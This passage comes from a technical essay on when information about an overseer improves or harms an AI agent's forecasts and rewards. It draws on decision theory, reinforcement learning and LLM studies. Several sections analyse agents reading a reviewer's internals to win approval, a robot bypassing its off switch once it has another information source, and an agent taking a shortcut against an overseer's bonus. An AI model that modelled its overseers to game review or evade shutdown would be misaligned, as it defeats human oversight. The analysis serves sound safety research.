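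The argument also holds only if looking changes what the agent does, because both the gain in reward and the loss in accuracy come from that change. If the agent would submit the same patch whatever it found, looking would bring it no extra reward and could only improve its forecast of the verdict.

It is less clear that the better action will be the less certain one. Suppose cautious work earned 4 instead of 6. An agent that didn't know the overseer's type would then do bold work, which is worth 5, and its forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25. After looking, it would still be cautious with a strict overseer and bold with a lenient one, for an expected reward of 6.5 and an average score of 0.045. Looking would again be worth 1.5, but this time it would make the forecasts much better. So the value of the information doesn't determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Accuracy falls when the agent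 would have chosen cautious work without the information and rises when it would have chosen bold work.

The overseer's verdicts must also remain partly random after the agent has seen the internals. This is plausible for a human reviewer, or for a language-model grader that may judge the same patch differently each time. If the grader is a fixed program and the agent can read and follow all of its code, the agent can forecast every verdict with certainty. Its Brier score will then be 0 whatever patch it submits, so seeing the internals can't worsen its score.

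The argument is about an agent that weighs whether to look. Agents like the models in Tafveez's experiment, which responded only modestly to the stated risk, might have much cruder reasons for looking than a gain of 1.5 points.

### When the agent can use only one source

An agent may also accept worse forecasts when this means actually knowing less about what its overseer will do. This can happen when the agent must choose between using the log of past verdicts and using the overseer's internals. For example, a language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the reviewer's rules and notes may leave no room for the log.

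The agent must forecast 100 verdicts. In 95 routine cases it would do the same thing whatever verdict it expected, so a correct forecast earns nothing. In 5 decisive cases it must choose between two versions of a patch, and a correct forecast earns 10 points. The log contains thousands of routine verdicts and hardly any decisive ones. The internals are enough to predict the decisive verdicts, but they omit some of the reviewer's habits, such as letting small patches through without applying every rule.

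| Source | Right on routine cases | Right on decisive cases | Right overall | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99% | 50% | 96.6% | 25 |
| Internals | 90% | 100% | 90.5% | 50 |

The agent forecasts better with the log but earns twice as much with the internals. If it already had the log in memory, it would gain 25 points by replacing it with the internals, although its error rate would rise from about 3.5% to 9.5%. Its forecasts would still be worse with the internals if it stated probabilities instead of a flat yes or no. If it can tell routine cases from decisive ones and its forecasts are calibrated, its average Brier score is 0.022 with the log and 0.086 with the internals.

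Whether the internals are the better source depends on how unequal the stakes are. If a correct routine forecast were worth r points, the internals would still be better as long as 85.5r + 50 is greater than 94.05r + 25, or r is below about 2.9. If every correct forecast were worth 10 points, the agent would score 965.5 with the log and 905 with the internals.

The trade-off also depends on the agent lacking room for both sources. With room for both, it could use the log for routine cases and the internals for decisive ones, so it would be right 99% of the time and still earn 50 points. Good's theorem concerns an agent that adds free information to what it already has, whereas the agent here gives up some information to make room for other information. In Blackwell's terms, neither source is a garbled copy of the other, so which one is better depends on the decision.

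### Accuracy and reward in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have long known that a more accurate model of the world does not always lead to better actions. In most of their experiments, the researchers decided what the system would learn. The results therefore show whether greater accuracy can fail to increase reward, but not whether an agent would itself choose the less accurate source.

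Much of the early work concerns *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions and then plans with those predictions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used the term *objective mismatch* for training such a model for accuracy when its purpose is to earn reward. They compared 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured across the whole range of possible situations. They also adjusted the last layer of one cart model to make it perform badly without becoming less accurate. Its reward fell from 176 to 98, while its accuracy on the test data rose slightly. Although this was a deliberate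 attack, it shows that a standard accuracy measure may reveal little about the few predictions that matter.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a planner needs from its model. Such a planner often judges a situation s by its expected immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows:

T v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

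Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, v is the current estimate of how good each situation is, and γ is a discount for later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value estimates if this calculation gives the same result with both. For an agent that cared only about approval, a model of a reviewer that predicted every approval correctly but got the wording of every comment wrong would be as good as a perfect one.

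Grimm and colleagues proved that the most accurate model of a given kind may fail this test even when another model of that kind passes it. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for accuracy, especially when the models had little capacity. They also showed that fewer models pass as the set of policies and value estimates grows, until only the perfect model passes. An agent that faces one kind of decision may therefore do well with an inaccurate model of its overseer, but it needs a more accurate one as it faces more kinds of decisions.

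*Decision-focused learning* applies the same idea to forecasts that feed into a choice, such as a route or an investment. The developer trains the system to minimize the cost of the resulting choices rather than the error of the forecasts. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. The line that best fits the cost data misplaces the point where the cheaper road changes, while a line with a much worse fit places it correctly and leads to nearly optimal choices. Liu therefore recommends collecting data near this switching point, where errors affect the choice.

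The strict-or-lenient example also has a switching point, at a 0.6 probability of approval, above which bold work is worth more than cautious work. Suppose the true probability is 0.65. A forecast of 0.55 is off by only 0.10, but it makes the agent choose cautious work and lose 0.5 points of expected reward. A forecast of 1 is off by 0.35 but still leads to the right choice. However, an error in this example can reduce expected reward by at most ten times the size of the error. Liu gives a general bound of the same kind, which implies that a perfect forecast never leads to a bad decision.

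Sometimes a good decision depends only on how the forecasts rank the options. *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) cites an argument by Mandi and colleagues that a choice remains optimal if the forecasts rank the best option first, however wrong the numbers are. For example, an agent might have three drafts that would earn the same if approved. If their true probabilities of approval are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 but the agent forecasts 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, it would still submit the draft most likely to be approved.

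Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, argue that accuracy and good decisions are not inherently at odds. They show that, under certain conditions, the training signal for better decisions is the ordinary prediction error with the part irrelevant to the decision removed. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, found that training on decisions alone can be unstable and that using prediction error to guide it leads to better decisions. Liu adds that decision-focused training can do better when the model is too simple to describe the truth, but learns more slowly when the model is adequate. An agent is therefore most likely to trade accuracy for reward when its model of its overseer is limited or mistaken.

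### Recent results

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that closely resembles the example of routine and decisive cases. A model must choose between two options. Each produces one bit that determines the reward, followed by ten irrelevant bits. For the better option, the reward bit is 1 with probability 0.8 and each irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.1. For the worse option, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The model must use a single probability for all eleven bits of an option, and the most accurate choice is the average, about 0.16 for the better option and 0.85 for the worse. It therefore predicts a higher reward for the worse option and always picks it. The same model fitted to the reward bit alone would always pick the better one. As with the agent that has room for only one source, the problem is limited capacity, because a model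 with a separate number for the reward bit would get both the forecasts and the choice right.

Lee, Yang and colleagues also built a system that predicts which of two machine-learning programs will score higher, a task much like forecasting a grader. They trained it on the results of real runs to predict the winner directly, without first predicting how each run would go. It picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. But even a correct forecast of the likely winner can be a poor guide to reward. In an example from the same paper, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second is more likely to win, but its expected score is only about 0.31.

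Extra accuracy can also stop being useful. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued to train a model that plans how to push a block into place. The first round of training cut its prediction error by 32% and raised its success rate by 4.4 percentage points. Across fifteen versions saved after that point, the error fell further but had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.010). In a navigation task, the success rate fell by 0.7 points when the error was cut by 93%, a difference indistinguishable from no change. Their tests could not detect effects smaller than about 4 to 7 points, so the extra accuracy may still have helped or harmed a little.

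In other cases, performance gets worse while accuracy improves. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that a model's prediction error for a simulated lunar lander kept falling, while the reward could rise, peak and then collapse. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that such failures can occur because planners seek out situations in which their model is too optimistic. An agent that submits whichever draft has the highest forecast of approval will likewise tend to pick drafts that it overrates. Its forecasts may then be less accurate for submitted drafts than for all drafts. Unlike the loss in the strict-or-lenient example, this one involves false beliefs.

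In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with a small language model that does household tasks in a text game. They trained one version to predict what it would observe after each action, another to predict observations from unrelated moments, and a third with random rewards.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed, with a list of allowed actions | Tasks completed, without the list |
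|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 8.95% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 14.52% |
| Random reward | 52.75% | 30.41% | 14.34% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model worse at predicting than before training, yet it completed three times as many tasks with the list. Without the list, it also did better than the version trained on true observations. But the results do not show that the model benefited from information that mattered more to its decisions. Random rewards worked nearly as well, and all the trained versions compared more possible actions and repeated themselves less, which probably explains most of the improvement. With the list, the version trained on true observations did slightly better, so accurate prediction may also have helped.

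The nearest evidence on modelling an overseer comes from models of human behaviour. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to drive among model drivers or to take objects from model people. No measure of how closely a model resembled real human data consistently predicted its usefulness as a training partner across the two tasks. A driving policy trained with one standard driver model earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested with that kind of driver, and policies trained with five other models did better in the same test. Some unrealistic drivers that crashed in 45–63% of simulations were useful partners, perhaps because they exposed the robot to harder situations, but drivers that moved at random and crashed in more than 90% were poor partners.

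The robots used these models for practice, not for forecasts, and all the people in the tests were simulated. Still, if the result carries over to overseers, a coding agent might learn more by practising with an imitation of its reviewer that is harsher than the real one than with an imitation that copies the reviewer's usual verdicts exactly.

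## How extra information can make a learner's predictions worse

An agent that reads about its overseer can also become worse at predicting the overseer's verdicts on the same patches. The accuracy version of Good's theorem shows that an ideal agent can never expect this, because it gives each fact the right weight. A real learner has to estimate those weights from a limited number of cases. It may start from false assumptions about the overseer and may have no reliable way to ignore a fact that doesn't help.

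### A regression with too many features

Suppose the reviewer gives each patch a numerical score, measured from a known average, and the agent forecasts that score by linear regression. The forecast is a weighted sum of p features of the patch, such as its length or the number of tests it passes. The agent chooses the weights by *least squares*, which minimizes the total squared difference between forecast and score over n past cases. Assume that the features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the score is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise. Let s be the *residual variance*, the average squared error that would remain if the agent knew the best weights.

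The agent has to estimate the weights, so its expected squared error on a new case is larger than s:

s × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

To derive this, let X be the table of past features, with n rows and p columns. Noise in the past scores causes errors in the estimated weights, with covariance s(XᵀX)⁻¹. On a new case, the agent multiplies each weight by a feature with variance 1, so the expected squared error grows by the sum of the variances of the weight errors. For independent normal features, each diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages 1/(n − p − 1), so each of the p weights adds s/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error.

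Suppose that predicting the score from five features of the reviewer's past behaviour leaves a residual variance of 1. The agent then gets 25 more features by reading the reviewer's internals. These lower the residual variance to 0.8, so the internals do contain information about the score.

| Past cases | Expected error with 5 behavioural features | Expected error with all 30 features |
|---|---|---|
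| 32 | 1.19 | 24.80 |
| 50 | 1.11 | 2.06 |
| 131 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 500 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

With 50 past cases, adding the internals nearly doubles the error. The agent has to estimate 30 weights instead of 5, and the errors in those estimates add far more to the prediction error than the 0.2 that the new features could remove. The estimates improve with more cases, and the two regressions have equal error at 131 cases. If the 25 features had been irrelevant, s would have stayed at 1, and adding them would have increased the error at any number of cases. With 500 cases, the error would have been 1.06 instead of 1.01.

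Least squares causes this problem because it does not penalize large weights. Methods that favor smaller weights are called *regularization*. One of them, ridge regression, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the agent applies this penalty only to the 25 weights for the internals. A huge penalty forces these weights to zero, which brings back the five-feature regression and its error of 1.11. With no penalty, the error is 2.06. The agent can choose any penalty in this range, so the best one predicts at least as well as leaving the internals out.

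A good prior leads to the same method. If the 25 features together explain 0.2 of the variance, the average squared weight is 0.2/25 = 0.008. An agent that gives each of these weights a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.008, and then conditionalizes, will make the same forecasts as ridge regression with a penalty of 0.8/0.008 = 100. Its expected error is about 1.05 with 50 cases, 0.93 with 131 and 0.84 with 500, so the internals now help at all three sample sizes. But the agent must know roughly how much the internals matter. It could estimate the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the weights on some cases and testing them on others, but 50 cases give only a rough estimate.

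### Learners with the wrong model

More data eventually fixes the problem with least squares, but it may not help a learner whose model is *misspecified*, meaning that none of the model's hypotheses is true.

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford proved that a Bayesian learner can keep predicting badly no matter how many cases it sees. Their learner predicts a yes-or-no answer from an endless list of yes-or-no features, and each of its hypotheses is a rule that copies one feature. The proof covers a range of error rates. Suppose, for example, that one good rule is wrong 20% of the time and all the others, the bad rules, are each wrong 35% of the time. The bad rules are always right on easy cases, but 70% of cases are hard, and on those each bad rule is right or wrong as if by a coin toss.

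After 20 cases, about 14 of them hard, any particular bad rule has about a 1 in 16,000 (2¹⁴) chance of a perfect record. Since the list is endless, some bad rule will have one. The learner's prior counts against rules far down the list, but not by enough. It lowers the lucky rule's probability by about 0.70 bits per case, where each bit is a factor of two, while mistakes lower the good rule's probability by 0.72 bits per case. As cases accumulate, this difference adds up and the learner becomes almost certain of a lucky rule, which then fails on 35% of new cases. An agent that could see only the good rule's feature would be wrong 20% of the time.

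The false assumption is that the best rule's mistakes are random and equally likely whatever the other features show. The other features all agree on the easy cases and together reveal the right answer. No hypothesis about a single rule allows for this. If one hypothesis were exactly true, an older theorem by Blackwell and Dubins would guarantee that the learner settled on it. Grünwald and Langford also describe a method that finds the good rule by weighing each rule's error rate against its prior probability in a different way.

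The proof requires the number of features to double with every one or two cases, and no overseer's files could supply that many. But Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in a regression of ordinary size. Only four features affected the outcome, and the learner could choose among models with up to 50. All its models assumed equal noise in every case, but half the cases had no noise and the other half had twice the average amount. The Bayesian learner gave more and more probability to complex models full of useless features, and it predicted badly. It predicted well when the noise was equal in every case.

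Bayesian ridge regression had the same problem, and recovered only with far more data than it would have needed under a correct model. So a reasonable prior doesn't always make extra features harmless. Grünwald and van Ommen fixed the failure by giving each case less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes, choosing the weight based on how well the learner predicted each next case. They add that more study is needed to determine whether such failures occur in real data. A reviewer who approves trivial patches automatically but is erratic about difficult ones would produce data with this kind of uneven noise.

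### Mistaking an effect for a cause

*Imitation learning* trains a system to do what an expert would do, so the system is in effect predicting the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that more inputs can make such a system worse. In its example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A system trained only on video of the road has to learn from the road when to brake. A system whose video also shows the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly. When that system drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

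To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Both networks in a pair had the same design and the same expert demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action as input, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. When the networks had to act on their own, those without the extra input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the held-out demonstrations better but earned less reward.

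They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with cars in a realistic video game. Systems that saw the car's past path as well as the current scene had a lower prediction error on held-out demonstrations than systems that saw only the scene (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99). But they drove worse, with an average of 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

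An agent could make the same mistake with its overseer's files. Suppose the reviewer writes a note explaining each rejection but writes none for approvals. An agent that learned this pattern from the records of finished reviews would forecast approval with certainty for every new patch, because the reviewer hasn't written a note about it yet. If the reviewer approves 90% of patches, the agent's average Brier score would be 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.09 it would get by forecasting the overall approval rate.

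The usual check is to test predictions on past cases that were set aside, but this doesn't catch the mistake because the notes are there in those cases too. de Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset by letting the network act and recording its reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where the misleading input is the expert's previous action, and its method needs only the recorded demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) hide misleading inputs after experimenting with each run's starting state. All these methods stop the learner from using some of its information.

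### Irrelevant text and language models

When a language model reads its overseer's files, the text goes into its context, the material it processes before it answers, instead of being fitted with a regression. Even irrelevant text in the context can affect the answer. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score a model gives to "Berlin". The paper traces this to certain attention heads, the components that draw on earlier words. When they attend to the irrelevant sentence, they give less direct support to the right answer.

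A lower score does not always mean a wrong answer, but *NanoKnow* (2026) found that irrelevant text also reduced the accuracy of nanochat, a small open language model. Adding an unrelated passage to a prompt that otherwise contained only the question lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on one set of questions and 1.5 points on another. Irrelevant passages also lowered accuracy when the prompt included a passage with the answer. In one arrangement, accuracy fell from 44.7% with one irrelevant passage to 37.8% with four.

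An irrelevant passage seems to do more harm the more easily the model can confuse it with the relevant one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could find a particular item among distractors. When the distractors had clearly different labels, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100% however many there were. But when one of fifty distractors was easy to confuse with the target, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. When all fifty were easy to confuse, the model failed every time. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop is too large to be chance.

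Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distractors became more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought and gave fewer correct answers. The models apparently treated the distractors as useful and reasoned about them. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for irrelevant text in the prompt, but irrelevant text inside an image lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer.

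An overseer's internals may well contain this kind of easily confused text. A reviewer's folder could hold last year's rulebook, a draft that nobody adopted and the rules for another team, all worded almost the same as the current rules. An agent that searched the whole folder could then make worse predictions than one that read only the log, even though the folder contained the current rules. The experiments above didn't test this, since they used factual questions, retrieval and reasoning problems. The researchers also chose the irrelevant text, so the results don't show whether a model would have sought it out. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026), which is somewhat closer to oversight, found that language models monitoring other models often judged them better with less information.

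### Interviews that lowered accuracy

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) studied whether extra information made people's predictions worse and whether people wanted it anyway. In their main experiment, 76 Carnegie Mellon students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. They also received the student's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best single statistical predictor. Most also predicted the grade average of a student they had not interviewed, using only the background information.

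Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Without an interview, the correlation was 0.61. The students would have done best by using the earlier grade average as their prediction, which had a correlation of 0.65.

In some of the interviews, after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. No interviewer exposed the trick. Interviewers who got these random answers predicted no worse than those who got honest ones. They also rated the information at least as highly, at 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for honest yes-or-no answers and 3.12 for ordinary conversation.

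Dana and colleagues attribute the results to two tendencies. One is *dilution*, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information. The other is *sensemaking*, the ability to build a coherent story about someone from almost any set of answers. Sensemaking would also explain why the interviewers didn't notice the harm, since a coherent impression feels like knowledge even when it is wrong.

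In a third study, 169 students read a description of the experiment and ranked the kinds of interview by how much each would help them predict accurately. The most common ranking put ordinary conversation first and no interview last. Most students (57%) preferred a completely random interview to none. They favored interviews, which had made predictions less accurate in the main experiment, because they expected the interviews to help.

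The evidence that people want such information is more consistent than the evidence that it worsens their predictions. The main experiment covered only seven semester grades from five interviewees. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and their predictions were about equally accurate with an interview (0.28) and without (0.26). The harm was still significant when Dana and colleagues combined the two studies. But *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) did not find the expected dilution when 796 people received either useful information alone or useful and useless information together. These participants also predicted grades but conducted no interviews, so the result is stronger evidence against dilution as a general explanation than against the harm from interviewing.

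*Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* (Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, 2022) describes another experiment in which interview ratings made people's predictions less accurate because people gave them too much weight. In the paper's own study, 68 students predicted the grades of university applicants. The students had learned that applicants' personal statements were poor predictors, but they still found the statements more informative as text than as numerical ratings, and gave the text somewhat more weight. Their predictions were about equally accurate whether they saw text or ratings. Niessen and colleagues say that regression models, unlike people, are excellent at ignoring useless information because they give it small weights. As the earlier example shows, this is true only when the model has many more cases than features, or a suitable penalty.

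### When a learner would look anyway

A learner that wants accurate forecasts will seek harmful information if it overrates its ability to use it. (One that doubts its own updating may decline to look.) The regression learner could easily make this mistake if it judged its forecasts by how well they fit the past. The average squared gap on the same n cases that it used to set the weights is expected to be

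s × (1 − p / n)

With 50 cases, the agent's apparent error is 0.90 using the five behavioural features and 0.32 using all thirty. The agent would see its apparent error fall by almost two thirds after reading the internals, while its error on new cases rose from 1.11 to 2.06. It would conclude that the internals were very useful and look for more of them. The interviewers made a similar mistake when they judged an interview by how much it seemed to tell them about the student.

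Feedback on new forecasts would correct the mistake. Suppose the agent forecasts each new score twice, once with the internals and once without, and compares both forecasts with the reviewer's actual score. With weights learned from 50 cases, the forecasts with the internals are worse by 0.95 on average. The gap varies a lot from case to case, so the agent needs roughly 35 scored forecasts before the expected gap is twice its standard error. It could then stop reading the internals, or give them less weight and perhaps benefit from them.

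An agent that rarely learns its overseer's scores would take much longer to notice the harm. If the reviewer scored only one patch in twenty, those 35 forecasts would take 700 patches. A smaller harm is even harder to detect. With weights learned from 100 cases, the internals add only about 0.09 to the error, and the agent would need roughly 900 scored forecasts to notice. If it also learned from those scores, it would by then have far more than the 131 cases at which the internals begin to help. So a small harm of this kind would probably end before the agent discovered it. But if the agent's model is misspecified, its errors can remain no matter how many cases it learns from.

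The feedback also has to come from the situation in which the agent will use its forecasts. Wang and colleagues' driving systems would have passed a test on recorded demonstrations, where the car's past path improved their predictions. The damage appeared only when the systems drove the car themselves. For an agent forecasting a reviewer's decision, this means scoring forecasts it made before the reviewer decided, using only the files that existed at that time.

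It may also help to train language models directly on how they use information. In *Lost in the Noise*, a reward that discouraged models from reasoning about distractors led to higher accuracy than a reward for correct answers alone. A model trained only on whether its forecasts came true might therefore learn more slowly which of its overseer's files to ignore.

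## Agents that turn down free information

A learner that doubts its ability to use information might choose not to read its overseer's files, even when reading them takes no time or resources. Under Good's theorem, an ideal agent has no reason to refuse such information. AI safety researchers have used the same reasoning to argue that a suitably designed machine would let people switch it off.

### Deferring as a way of learning

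The argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action with utility U for a human, where U may be negative and switching the robot off has utility 0. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's, but it is unsure what the human wants, so it does not know U. It can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

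Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's utility for Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and approves, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the utility is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

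The difference of 8 is the value of the information in Alice's answer, which tells Rob whether U is above or below zero. That is all Rob needs to know to decide whether to book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never does better by bypassing her, and does strictly worse if it thinks U could be positive or negative. A confident robot still has an incentive to ask, but a smaller one. If Rob's range for U runs from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

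Alice's answer has to depend on what she wants. If Rob thought she approved half of all proposals at random, asking about the first hotel would be worth only 5, and he would treat the off switch as a random hazard. Her answer also has to be Rob's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An agent that can read its overseer's internals has such a source. If Alice's files show whether she would like the hotel, Rob can read them and earn the same 18 without letting her decide. An agent can therefore value information about its overseer without accepting the overseer's control.

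The incentive to ask also depends on the assumptions behind Good's theorem. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, says the theorem first appeared in a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, but most work on its exceptions is much more recent.

### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of *risk-weighted* expected utility, which lets an agent give the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes, from worst to best, the value of an option is

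u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) show in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* how such an agent can refuse free evidence. In their example, the agent holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and must choose between two lotteries. The first pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If r(x) = x² and utility equals money, the first lottery is worth 1,000 and the second is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent prefers the first.

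Suppose the agent could find out whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the second lottery offers a 10 in 11 chance of $2,000, which the agent values at about 1,653, so it would switch. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing the second lottery, which the agent currently likes less, so it prefers not to find out.

An agent can refuse in the same way when the overseer is equally likely to be strict or lenient. If the agent doesn't look, it does cautious work and gets 6. If it looks, it gets 0 with probability 0.05, 6 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.45. An agent with r(x) = x² values looking at about 6.2, so it still looks. An agent with r(x) = x³ values looking at about 5.5, so it refuses.

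The agent refuses the information because of the 5% of cases in which it learns that the overseer is lenient, does bold work and has it rejected anyway. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which the possible gains may not offset. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the gains always offset this risk.

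Buchak has suggested that this refusal might be sensible in practice but still a mistake for an agent that wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue instead that an agent that pursues accuracy in the same risk-avoiding way can also have reason to avoid evidence, although they have to adapt the usual measures of accuracy to such agents. If they are right, even an agent that cares only about forecasting its overseer well might choose not to read the rulebook.

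This assumes that the agent will make a new choice after it looks. An agent that could commit to a plan beforehand would be no worse off for looking, because it could plan to keep the first lottery whatever it found out.

### Agents without exact probabilities

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has one definite probability for each possibility. An agent with little evidence might have only a range of probabilities, and learning something can widen that range.

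Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the overseer is lenient or strict, so the agent gives "lenient" a probability of 0.5. The agent can read a note that says which. The note's author either always names the right type or always names the wrong one, and the agent knows so little about the author that it gives "truthful" a range of probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9. If the note says "lenient", the probability that the overseer is lenient equals the probability that the author is truthful, so it now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the note says "strict", the range is the same. Reading the note therefore replaces an exact probability with a wide range whatever the note says, which philosophers call *dilation*.

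Whether dilation harms the agent depends on its decision rule. Suppose the agent judges each option by the lowest expected utility in its range, and cautious work earns 4. Before reading the note, the agent values bold work at 5 and chooses it. After reading, the lowest expected utility of bold work is 1.8, so the agent chooses cautious work and gets 4. It can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 1 in expected utility to avoid reading the note. As with risk-weighted utility, the problem would disappear if the agent could commit in advance to ignoring the note.

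Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe a conflict between two compelling positions: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, quoted in Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, conclude that the only theory they know that rules out such payments is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that meets certain technical conditions. Some philosophers count this against the alternatives. But an agent with no basis for an exact probability gains nothing by inventing one, so the advantage of a single prior doesn't resolve the conflict.

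### When a choice is evidence about the overseer

In the version of decision theory that Good used, the probability of a state doesn't depend on what the agent does. Two other theories cover cases where it might. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had chosen that act. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act would bring about. Neth cites Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) and Maher (1990) for the point that Good's argument can fail under both theories when acts and states are correlated.

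Suppose an overseer whose predictions are right 90% of the time has already predicted whether an agent will take a shortcut worth 1. The overseer awarded a bonus of 10 if it predicted no shortcut, and recorded the bonus decision in a file that the agent can open. If it doesn't open the file, an agent that follows evidential decision theory values refraining at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking the shortcut at 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2, so it refrains.

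After reading the file, the agent would know whether it has the bonus, and it would take the shortcut because that adds 1 either way. But the agent can foresee this, and taking the shortcut is evidence that the overseer predicted it. The agent therefore values opening the file at only 2 and would give up as much as 7 to leave it closed. A causal agent would take the shortcut whether or not it read the file, so in this example it has no reason to avoid reading it.

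A causal agent can have a reason to refuse free information when looking at it is a sign of something bad. Suppose developers who build strict overseers also tend to build inquisitive agents, so an agent that opens a certain file is more likely to have a strict overseer. The file contains nothing useful. The agent thinks its overseer has a 0.5 probability of being lenient. It plans to do bold work, which has an expected value of 5, rather than cautious work, which has a value of 4. If it opened the file, it would notice that it had done so and lower its probability of a lenient overseer to 0.3. The expected value of bold work would then be 3.4, so the agent would switch to cautious work. But it decides whether to open the file using the probability of 0.5, because opening a file can't make the overseer strict. At that probability, switching would lower its expected value by 1, so it leaves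 the file closed.

### Evidence that does not sort cases cleanly

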